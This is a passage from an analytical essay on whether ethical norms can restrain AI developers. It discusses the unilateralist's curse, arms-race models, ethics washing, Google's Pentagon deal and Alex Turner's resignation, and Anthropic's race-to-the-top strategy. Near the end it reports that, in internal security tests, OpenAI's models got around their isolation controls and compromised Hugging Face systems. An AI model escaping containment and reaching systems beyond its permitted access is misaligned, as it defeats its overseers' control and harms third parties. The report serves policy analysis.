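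The result holds only if the actors decide independently. If all ten shared one judgement, so that they all went ahead or all held back, the chance would be only 5 per cent. A norm of consulting one another before acting could therefore reduce the danger without making anyone more cautious. Competition has the opposite effect, because one actor's decision to build makes the others more likely to follow.

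The critic's case is stronger over longer periods. If each actor has a 5 per cent chance of going ahead in any one year, the chance that at least one of ten does so within a decade is over 99 per cent. If a norm persuades half of them not to, the chance is still 92 per cent, though the average wait rises from about two and a half years to nearly four and a half. A norm that may look like partial prevention in a single year therefore amounts to delay over a longer period. The value of that delay depends on how people use it.

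### The unilateralist's curse

The actor who goes ahead need not be greedy or reckless. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) applies the same formula to actors who all want to do good. In its example, twenty nations can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen study the plan and decide against it, but the twentieth judges that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, cooling the whole planet.

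In their model, an initiative has a true value that nobody knows. Each actor's estimate equals the true value plus a random error, and the actor goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The errors are independent and as likely to be too low as too high, so no individual actor is biased towards action. The group is still biased towards action, because one positive estimate is enough for the initiative to go ahead, even if the average estimate is negative. This is similar to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has overestimated what the item is worth.

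Suppose the true value is −1, so the initiative does harm, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An actor goes ahead by mistake only if its error is greater than 1, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is about 50 per cent with four such actors and 82 per cent with ten.

Bostrom and colleagues give the physicist Joseph Rotblat as a possible real example. In 1939 Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off an explosive chain reaction, and at first decided to tell no one. When war broke out he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. Other physicists may have kept the same secret for the same reason, but their silence made no difference once he spoke.

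They propose a principle of conformity, under which an actor in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. One way is to require a higher estimated value before acting. If the true values of initiatives also vary normally around zero with a standard deviation of 1, two actors should ideally act only when their estimate exceeds 0.54. For four actors, the threshold rises to 1. Another way is to follow a majority vote. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, because height is unrelated to optimism.

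Scientists have sometimes done something similar without being legally required to. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The suspension held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

The unilateralist's curse only partly supports the bypass critique. It explains how a harmful system could appear even if every laboratory meant well. But well-meaning actors have a reason to follow a norm of restraint once they understand the problem, so ethics should work best among them. A determined developer who wants the system for profit or power has no such reason. Bostrom and colleagues describe a nation that wants to vote on a geoengineering project but will go ahead whatever the result. The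 other nations could exclude it from the vote, but it could still act. National laws do not solve the problem either, because the nation that views the project most favourably is the most likely to permit it.

Conformity also has a downside. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret documents that revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access presumably thought it wrong to do so. A norm against acting alone would have required him to keep quiet. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, defends unilateral action on the whole. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the dissenters who turned out to be right and forget the rest, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards action did them good. An engineer who publicly exposes a dangerous AI project also acts alone, so a norm strong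 enough to stop a reckless release could silence the people most likely to warn about it.

### A race to build first

Developers in a race may cut corners on safety even when they understand the danger perfectly, unlike actors in the unilateralist's curse, who go ahead because they misjudge it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

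The result depends on the number of teams (n), the range of their capabilities (µ), and their enmity (e). Each team's capability varies at random between 0 and µ, so when µ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to the others, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

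In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se, so it gains εse/µ. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). The probability of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least as large as en.

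With µ set at 1 for illustration, the formula gives these risks of disaster:

| Number of teams | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 50% | 0% |
| Five | 80% | 60% |

More information usually increases the risk. If two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader with a close rival has to skimp on safety to stay ahead. Extra teams also increase the risk in most versions of the model, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a good deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

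Armstrong and colleagues give no team the option of staying out, so somebody wins every race by assumption, and their model can't show that somebody will always build the system. But even if the critics are right that somebody will, the model gives a reason to care about restraint. Persuading three of five bitter rivals to withdraw lowers the risk from 80 to 50 per cent, although the AI still gets built. Building trust between teams, or merging them, also lowers the risk. These benefits depend on the teams being alike. If only the careful teams withdraw, the race may become more dangerous.

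Dasdan states the problem more generally. Suppose each actor does better by building, no matter what the others do, yet all of them would be better off if everyone held back than if everyone built. In a game played once, these two conditions guarantee that everyone builds and regrets it. Dasdan proves this with computer-checked proofs, and argues that AI development has the same structure if the real payoffs satisfy both conditions. Whether they do is uncertain. A developer that believes an uncontrolled AI would kill its own staff may prefer to hold back if it trusts the others to do so, and then the first condition fails. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed some arms races in this way, as problems of trust.

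Actors who deal with each other repeatedly may also hold back because they expect the others to retaliate if they defect. This works only if they are patient and can detect a defection and punish it severely enough. A norm backed only by disapproval meets these requirements where developers can see one another's work and value their standing. It fails if the work is secret, or if a single win decides the whole contest, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

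### "If I don't, someone else will"

Developers often turn the bypass critique's prediction into an excuse, arguing that because somebody will build the system anyway, it is not wrong for them to build it. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this reasoning in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975), using the example of a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, truthfully, that another scientist would otherwise take the job.

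Glover noticed that the excuse would cover almost any wicked job, since somebody can always be found to work as a hired killer or a torturer. But anyone who judges acts only by their consequences will find it difficult to refute, because the scientist's refusal appears to change nothing.

Glover thought the familiar answer, asking what would happen if everyone did the same, failed for a reason he took from the philosopher David Lyons. A fair version of the test has to describe the scientist's situation fully, so it must ask what would happen if every qualified biologist took such a job when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it. The answer is that nothing would change. Leaving out what other people will do gives a different but dangerous answer. A country that disarmed because universal disarmament would be good could be destroyed if no other country disarmed.

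Glover had more confidence in the side effects of refusing. A scientist who turns down a weapons research job can do something more useful, while the person who takes it might not have done anything useful otherwise. Refusing on principle can also influence colleagues by making the work a little less respectable, and it lets the scientist campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. If the scientist accepts, the disappointed applicants will complain about the job market and do nothing to discredit weapons research. Acts of moral independence, Glover wrote, "help to create a climate where social pressures are less."

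Small effects of this kind can reinforce themselves, in what he called spirals. When people stop buying a currency, others lose confidence in it and stop buying too. If each resignation from a weapons laboratory made the next one easier, the early refusals would have a far larger effect than the vacancies they created. In the formula, a refusal would then lower the other actors' probabilities as well as the refuser's own.

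The excuse also depends on the replacement being as good as the original. The next candidate may need a year to learn the work, may do it badly, or may not exist if the skill is rare. A company may replace one supplier at once but have none left after losing several. Refusing can therefore make a difference even if somebody eventually does the job. It can also do harm, because a less competent replacement may build a less safe system. Past cases are needed to judge how often refusals stop a system and how often they only change who supplies it.

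Glover conceded that side effects might not always favour refusal. He thought the excuse might hold for a scientist with little influence, a large family to support and almost no chance of other work. He was more sceptical of a scientist who takes the job in order to do it slowly. Constant deception is hard to confine to one part of a life, and people who come to despise themselves may lose the self-respect that moral conduct depends on.

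His essay also discusses harms that add up gradually. In his example, a hundred armed bandits each steal a different villager's bowl of beans. Later, troubled by conscience, they return, and each takes a single bean from each of the hundred bowls. No bandit now noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the damage. A company that sells one more surveillance system to a city already full of them cannot excuse itself by saying that nobody will notice one more.

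Someone who thinks certain acts are wrong whatever their consequences doesn't need this reasoning to reject the excuse that others will build harmful AI anyway. But refusing still protects nobody else if an equally able rival takes the job.

### Which premises are empirical

All four premises of the bypass critique are empirical, and whether they hold varies by technology. A system's value depends on what it can do, but developers act on what they believe it can do, and warnings may raise their expectations. The number of actors able to build it depends on money, skilled staff and specialised chips, so governments could reduce that number by controlling the chips. Whether a capable actor will reject the norm has to be judged from what companies, researchers and states have done when censure was the only penalty. The claim that one actor is enough is the hardest to test for the most dangerous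 systems, because nobody has yet observed the catastrophe in question.

The claim that a developer is justified in building a harmful system because someone else will is a moral one, and evidence alone cannot settle it. But it also depends on a prediction that someone else would build the system as quickly and as well, and would ignore the first developer's refusal. Developers who use this excuse seldom have to show that any of this is true.

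## The case that ethics without enforcement fails inside companies

The bypass critique concerns developers who reject ethical norms. Other critics think ethics-based governance breaks down sooner, inside companies that accept and publish those norms. A company that promises not to build something can change its mind, and nobody can hold it to the promise if breaking it carries no penalty. Persuading half of a group of hesitant developers helps a good deal if they stay persuaded, but much less if each can reconsider whenever a large contract comes up.

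### What medicine has and AI lacks

Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the Oxford Internet Institute, made the best-known version of this argument in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). He thought the principles AI had borrowed from medical ethics worked in medicine because the profession had four features that AI development lacked.

Doctors and patients both want the patient to get well, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. An AI developer works for a company whose interests may conflict with those of the people its system affects. Medicine's long professional history has also given doctors a detailed picture of what a good doctor does. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable tradition.

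The other two differences concern what happens after everyone has agreed on the principles. Medicine has ethics committees, professional societies and many past cases, which help doctors work out what a principle requires for a particular patient. AI has few tested methods for doing this. Medicine also backs its rules with legal and professional penalties, which AI development mostly lacks.

Mittelstadt still saw a role for ethics. He suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems and paying more attention to the ethics of organisations than to the conscience of individual engineers. Some of what he found missing could develop with time, as it did in medicine. The conflict of interest is harder to fix, because a company that sells AI has to answer to its investors and customers no matter how mature the profession becomes.

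### Useless principles and ethics washing

Munn (2022) argues in *The uselessness of AI ethics* that AI principles do almost nothing to reduce harm. He calls them meaningless because a word such as "fairness" or "sustainability" can cover incompatible aims, so a company can define it to suit a product it has already decided to build. He calls them isolated because the industry engineers work in, and the universities that trained them, mostly ignore ethics. He calls them toothless because companies face no consequences for breaking them.

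Munn also thinks principles do damage by taking money and attention that could have gone to something better. He does not estimate how much they take, and a company that stopped writing principles might not spend the savings on anything more useful. He recommends auditing as one alternative, and the success of the face-analysis audits by Joy Buolamwini and her colleagues supports that recommendation.

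Critics who accuse companies of ethics washing also question their motives. Munn cites Paul Nemitz, a European Commission official, who called the focus on ethics a clever corporate move because it postponed legislation. He also cites the researcher Rodrigo Ochigame, who found that the recommendations of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit body with company and civil-society members, consistently matched what the companies wanted. Motives are hard to prove from outside, so a more practical test is whether a company's ethics has ever led it to give up something it wanted. Some companies do better on that test than the accusation suggests.

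In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti accepted that companies used the word "ethics" to fend off regulation. But she thought many critics had responded by dismissing ethics altogether, which she called ethics bashing. In her view, they mistakenly treated moral philosophy as a public-relations exercise because companies had used it as one. She also thought they were wrong to treat it as an alternative to politics and organising, and to dismiss it as too academic to be useful in practice.

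Bietti defended ethics as inquiry into whether a practice is justified and how it fits with law, politics and economic power. This inquiry does not favour self-regulation, and it may lead people to conclude that a company's ethics board is a sham or that the law should prohibit a product. The critics rely on it themselves, because they need a moral argument to explain what is wrong with ethics washing.

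Her reply answers the charge against moral philosophy but gives little support to ethics-based governance, because she did not argue that company principles restrain companies. Someone can accept her whole argument and still agree with Munn that a list of principles on a website will not stop a product launch.

### Tests of codes, teams and promises

Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether reading a code of ethics changes what engineers decide. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios, each posing an ethical choice at work. They explicitly told some participants, but not others, to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society for computing. The researchers observed no effect on the answers.

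The participants judged invented cases with nothing at stake, so the experiment measured their opinions rather than their conduct. With 168 people, it could also have missed a small effect. But the setting favored the code in some ways, because the participants had it in front of them and no manager was pressing them to ignore it. Erik Fisher's questions in the Colorado laboratory had more effect, though twelve weeks of conversation is a much larger intervention than handing engineers a document.

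Interviews suggest why even people hired to work on ethics struggle inside companies. For Stanford HAI's *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), Sanna Ali and three colleagues interviewed 25 AI ethics practitioners, including employees, academics and consultants, and observed industry workshops and training programmes. The practitioners had little backing from senior leaders, so they relied on persuasion and diplomacy to get engineers and product managers to listen. Companies organised work around product launches and rewarded teams for meeting numerical targets, which do not capture prevented harms. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships practitioners depended on.

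A chief executive may sincerely believe in the company's principles while the bonus scheme pushes staff to act against them. The interviews are biased, though, because people who work on ethics see their own defeats more clearly than a product manager would, and we cannot tell from 25 of them how often they lose. Munn reports a similar finding from interviews at five companies involved in AI development, where all the participants called ethics important but said their development practices did not take it into account.

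*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" to mean that a company has ethical oversight on paper, but it has little influence on decisions because reviewers lack authority, time or a way to escalate concerns. Unlike ethics washing, this can happen without anyone trying to deceive the public. Frimpong finds it in all four companies. The evidence includes Google's dismissals of Timnit Gebru (Buolamwini's co-author on the first face-analysis audit) and her colleague Margaret Mitchell, and the departures of prominent safety researchers from OpenAI.

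The study is better at describing a mechanism than at showing how common it is. Frimpong worked alone from public documents and press reports, without interviews or internal records, and acknowledges that another researcher might have read them differently. The choice of companies is a more serious problem. Frimpong chose them partly because they had a documented governance controversy or ethical dispute, so the comparison was almost certain to find conflict. The study also includes no company under little competitive pressure, which it would need to show that competition was the cause. Frimpong found less visible conflict at Microsoft and treats the company as a sign that even mature oversight is at risk, but it could equally be a sign that mature oversight helps.

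Companies' promises to governments are easier to score. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including to test models before release and protect their trained parameters from theft. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed rubric for the commitments and graded 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over half. The companies did worst on securing their models' parameters, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

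A company that scored zero may still have protected its models well and said nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be specific and require companies to disclose how they meet them, since outsiders otherwise cannot tell whether a promise was kept. The scores also don't show what the companies would have done if they had promised nothing. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes a broader scorecard of safety practices, graded by a panel of experts. In its December 2025 edition, none of the eight companies assessed received more than a C+.

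Together, these studies show that a code or pledge alone has little measurable effect. They provide less evidence about what happens when thousands of employees decide that a pledge matters, as they did at Google.

### Google's pledge against weapons

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition in April asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and that dozens resigned the next month. Google decided not to renew the contract. On 7 June it published a set of AI principles, which Pichai called "concrete standards" that would affect business decisions, Digital Trends reported. *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* (CBS News) reports that he did not specify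 how anyone would hold the company to them. He also said Google would keep working with the military outside combat.

The principles included a list of applications that Google would not pursue. They led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract later in 2018, and by 2023 the company was running more than 500 internal reviews a year under them. But Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) printed the list with a warning that it "may evolve".

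Google dropped the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles on 4 February 2025, when Demis Hassabis, the head of its main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, co-wrote a post announcing new principles.

| What Google ruled out in 2018 | What the 2025 announcement kept |
|---|---|
| Technology likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks | A general test of whether benefits substantially outweigh risks |
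| Weapons and other technology whose main purpose or use is to injure people | Nothing specific |
| Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | Nothing specific |
| Technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | A promise to stay consistent with international law and human rights |

The first item on the old list had always required weighing harms against benefits. The revision extended that approach to weapons and surveillance, which Google had previously excluded outright.

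Google's announcement, *Responsible AI*, gave several reasons. It said that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that governments and standards bodies had published common frameworks that companies could follow. It also argued that democracies should lead the global competition in AI, and that companies sharing their values should work with them to support national security, among other aims. A later report, Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026), said the new principles reflected the company's latest understanding of the opportunities and risks.

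The first reason has some merit, because a rule that bans technology by its main purpose fits a missile guidance program better than a language model, which has no single purpose. That is a reason to rewrite the rule, but it does not explain why Google stopped promising not to build weapons. The shared frameworks are a poor substitute, since the example Google named, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, is also voluntary. The appeal to global competition is a version of the excuse that somebody else will build the technology anyway.

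*Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary, reports that the Pentagon adopted an AI strategy in January 2026 that required "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. Google accepted such terms on 27 April, according to a source quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The agreement lets the Pentagon use Google's AI on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026).

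Google's contract with the Pentagon states that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But legal experts quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) said this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, added that Google would have to remove technical safeguards that prevented the government from doing something lawful. The contract's limit to lawful uses also leaves room for what in practice amounts to mass surveillance, because American agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers and have AI assemble it into profiles.

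A Google spokesperson said the company was proud to join other AI and cloud companies in supporting national security, according to Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). The company also repeated its view that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. Google could therefore say that its values had not changed, even though it had given up the means of acting on them once the Pentagon had the model.

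### Turner's attempt to stop the deal

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent the early months of 2026 trying to prevent the agreement. His account, *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), describes in unusual detail the ways an employee might exert pressure and their limits.

Turner first ruled out the methods that had worked in 2018. He thought Google had learned to withstand petitions and would not care if a hundred research engineers resigned, but might respond differently to a few people it could hardly replace. He settled on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and co-leader of its Gemini models. In 2018 Dean, Hassabis and DeepMind as an organisation had all signed a public pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

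He wanted Dean to act alone because he distrusted coalitions. If several senior people threatened to leave together, Pichai could offer some of them large retention bonuses, and the rest would lose confidence once a few accepted. This is one of Glover's spirals in reverse, because each person who stays makes it harder for the next to leave.

About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to oppose a deal. In March Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, a rival developer that the Pentagon had blacklisted for refusing similar terms. Turner quotes a New York Times report that the signatures added to some officials' worries that Google might back out of a military contract, as it had in 2018.

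Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and a review body, and took it to a lunch with Dean on 17 March. Dean did not take up the suggestion that he lead the body. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to their subordinates, who liked the proposal but said he would not hear back for months. The senior staff did not answer his later messages. Managers had meanwhile assured him that the leadership shared his concerns and would not sign an agreement of this kind, but he learned from a group chat that it had signed one.

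More than 560 employees had published a letter against Google's classified AI deal with the Pentagon hours before the first reports of it, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The letter reached about a thousand signatures, well short of the 2018 petition. Laura Nolan, a former employee who had resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened the staff, and that after Maven the company had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Some employees did not know about the letter.

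Turner left on 9 June. He knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, the Android security director René Mayrhofer, whose departure Collins (2026) reported that month in *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*. Another DeepMind engineer, Sofia Liguori, resigned over military contracts in October, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). Dean left Google in August. Turner, who had criticised Dean for staying, added a note that Dean's departure honoured the pledge, but acknowledged that no public information connected it to the Pentagon. Dean left during a wider upheaval at the laboratory, described in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), in which Hassabis also gave up the chief executive's title.

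Turner was a participant with a grievance, and part of his case is inference. He infers that Dean never threatened to resign from the fact that the contract contains no binding limits. But he declines to describe their lunch, and Dean may have fought in private and lost. Whether he did makes little difference to the argument about ethics. If Dean did not fight, a signed pledge was not enough to make one of the few people who might have stopped the deal try to do so. If he did, even an employee of his standing could not get one enforceable sentence into the contract.

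Some evidence suggests that ethics can restrain companies even without enforcement. Turner notes that Google apparently withdrew from bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, so its reviewers can sometimes stop a project. He suspects that such reviews catch contracts that are obviously for weapons but miss agreements that leave the uses open. Google's 2018 pledge was also more than ethics washing, because the company gave up contracts it could have had and kept the pledge for more than six and a half years. The critics' stronger argument is that Google could withdraw the pledge with a blog post.

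Turner reaches a similar conclusion. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he writes that "society cannot rely on ethics-motivated people standing firm" and calls for binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation.

### Would a veto have helped?

If advice fails because managers can ignore it, one remedy is to give the advisers a veto. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes a veto that institutions could not simply override. It would cover the transfer and deployment of AI research, leaving researchers free to investigate and publish. The veto would be triggered by thresholds set in advance, such as credible military integration, surveillance of marginalised groups or breaches of international law. A committee would decide, its decisions could be appealed, and its members would be protected from retaliation.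 People exposed to the technology would have the same voting power on the committee as the technical experts.

Sahoo and colleagues support the idea with a small model. When n actors share responsibility for a decision, and α is the chance that each additional actor coordinates with the rest, the enforceable share of responsibility is α^(n−1)/n. With their default values of six actors and α = 0.95, this share is about 13 per cent. Competition also reduces restraint because each institution gains more from military work when its competitors hold back. The default values give a restraint level of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model multiplies the two figures, so even a flawless ethics review prevents only about 2 per cent of the harm.

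Sahoo and colleagues assume that a veto makes the enforceable share 1 and raises restraint to whatever level the veto sets. Their model clearly shows why they expect review without authority to fail, but it provides no evidence that a veto would succeed.

The Google agreement is a useful test because so much of its history is public. The proposed trigger, military integration, would have applied to it, since putting a model on classified military networks is military integration on any reading. But that trigger would also have applied to translation, logistics and other work that many of the protesters had no objection to. A veto tied to Google's 2018 pledge might have allowed the deal, because the pledge covered technology whose principal purpose or implementation was to injure people, and the company's lawyers could have argued that a general-purpose model did not qualify.

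Turner's proposal to Google contained no veto. *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, the version he later published, sets up a review body of seven senior staff that "cannot block contracts". The body would judge whether a contract kept a human in control of each use of force and avoided profiling people who were not under investigation. If the chief executive overruled it, the override would appear in a yearly count sent to the company's AI employees. Turner designed it this way partly so that Google's cloud division and lawyers might accept it. This arrangement would have been an improvement on a late-night group chat, but it would not have stopped the deal. The body could have objected in April, Pichai could have signed anyway, and the staff would have learned of the override from the yearly count.

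A binding veto probably would have stopped Google from signing, but it probably would not have produced a better contract, because the Pentagon's strategy required the terms the committee would have rejected. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have refused his conditions, and argues that Google could then have declined to sign. OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to supply models for classified work, so the military would still have had AI.

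A committee would also have had to act before there was evidence of misuse. A company can refuse to hand over a model, but it has little control once the model is running on a classified network. Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026) reported that the deal gave Google no veto over how the Pentagon used its AI, and Turner doubts that Google could observe the use. Limits in the contract are also uncertain, because many of these agreements appear to fall outside the main federal procurement rules. Lawfare points out that their safeguards are then whatever the two sides negotiated.

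There is also a democratic objection that Sahoo and colleagues do not fully answer. If an unelected ethics committee at a company such as Google can block lawful defence work, it takes a decision away from the elected government that runs the Pentagon. Supporters of a veto can reply that companies have always been free to turn down customers, and that "lawful" means little where Congress has not yet written the law. This reply is convincing for a single company, but less so if every capable supplier adopts the same veto, which would be necessary to keep the technology from the military.

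The hardest part is getting a veto that lasts. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that universities could write vetoes into their contracts, funders into their grants and conferences into their conditions for publication. None of those bodies had power over Google, which paid for its own research and sold the result directly. If Google had created its own veto in 2018, it could have abolished it in 2025 as easily as it abolished the pledge. DeepMind's founders had wanted a more durable arrangement, a separate structure under a semi-independent board, but by Turner's account Pichai refused. Without management's consent, only a law could have imposed a lasting veto.

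## The case for careful developers staying at the front

People who want a lasting safeguard at an AI company can avoid needing management's consent by running the company themselves. Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in 2021. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* divides their reasoning into two predictions. The first is that powerful AI will arrive whether or not safety-minded companies reach the frontier, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, so those companies have to stay there. The second is that competition over safety will raise standards across the rest of the industry. Dubach thinks the first prediction is holding up and the second is in trouble.

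Anthropic's founders therefore accepted most of the bypass critique but drew a different conclusion from it. Glover's weapons scientist says only that refusing the job would make no difference, whereas Amodei claims that Anthropic improves the outcome. That claim requires evidence that Anthropic's presence changes how its rivals behave.

### The race to the top

Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top". When a leading company adds a safeguard and keeps its customers, it shows that the safeguard is affordable, so rivals can no longer say that it would ruin them. Rivals may copy it because their own staff and customers ask why they haven't. Legislators can also require all companies to adopt a practice that already works at one, with less fear of demanding the impossible.

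A careful developer needs to be at the frontier because few people would learn much from a safeguard on a weak model. A mediocre chatbot could not explain well how to make a pathogen, so a filter that stops it from trying sacrifices little and proves little. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that if many developers can build powerful AI, the danger depends heavily on how they build it, including how carefully they train a model and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

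Amodei gave his fullest recent defence in a post on X on 21 October 2026, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He was answering Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised Anthropic after the leak of a draft AI bill the company had shared with Congress. Amodei wrote that the strategy has far more influence on the industry when the company pursuing it is among the leaders, and listed nine decisions from the past year that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost.

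Some of the nine items concerned public policy. Anthropic supported SB 53, California's safety law for frontier developers, when regulation was unpopular, and Amodei said it had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. He published an essay on AI policy, and the company backed export controls on chips. It also gave up customers by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies and by fighting the Pentagon over contract terms. The remaining items were strict biological safeguards, a delayed release, detailed public reports on its models' risks, and a contribution of 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund.

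The delayed release is the easiest to assess. In February 2026, Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models, which are strong at finding and exploiting software flaws. Until June, it shared them only with a small group of cyber defence partners while it built stronger safeguards. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei wrote, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. The delay gave defenders about four months to find and fix flaws, but it did not stop a comparable system from appearing elsewhere.

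A sacrifice is good evidence that a company means what it says, though Mowshowitz thinks other considerations forced Anthropic's choice in several of the nine cases. It is weaker evidence for a race to the top, because other companies may not imitate it.

Calvin's own list had nine items, including compute deals worth $500 billion, an in-house chip team, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei called the spending ordinary business. He accepted that the company could have better handled the remark, the draft bill and a letter to Congress about its models' hacking incidents. He thought his list far outweighed Calvin's, but his covered what Anthropic had given up, while much of Calvin's concerned how fast the company was moving.

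### What rivals copied

Published safety frameworks are the best evidence for the race to the top. In September 2023, Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards a model would need if it had certain dangerous abilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have adopted one, and finds that the frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Anthropic (2026) reports that some companies also added filters like its own against bioweapons requests.

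Anthropic cannot take all the credit for the frameworks. Anthropic (2023) credited the approach to the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a non-profit that tested models for dangerous abilities, in the first version of its policy. The British government was urging companies to adopt such policies at the same time. Rivals may have been responding to the government or copying the non-profit's idea, and might have adopted frameworks a little later even if Anthropic had never existed. But a proposal that a leading company has already adopted is much harder to dismiss than one from a non-profit.

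Rivals have been slower to copy choices that cost them sales. Amodei says competitors sometimes cite the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards to sell their own models. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI stopped supporting export controls while Anthropic kept supporting them. Google, OpenAI and xAI supplied the Pentagon for classified work after Anthropic refused similar terms. A framework requires some staff time and a few awkward disclosures, and it can earn a company goodwill with regulators. But when a company turns away a large customer, the revenue goes to whichever competitor accepts, which gives rivals a reason not to follow.

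OpenAI tightened its practices in 2026, but Anthropic's example may have had little to do with it. During internal security tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (OpenAI, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*). By August the company was rewriting its safety rules, and its new monitoring added about 20 per cent in computing overhead (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In September it concluded that its Astra model had reached the critical level for cybersecurity under its own framework, and that this required stronger safeguards (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before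 continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

An accident and the embarrassment that followed are enough to explain these changes. The framework still mattered, because OpenAI already had a threshold to judge Astra against, and OpenAI might not have written one in 2023 without Anthropic's example.

### The promise to pause

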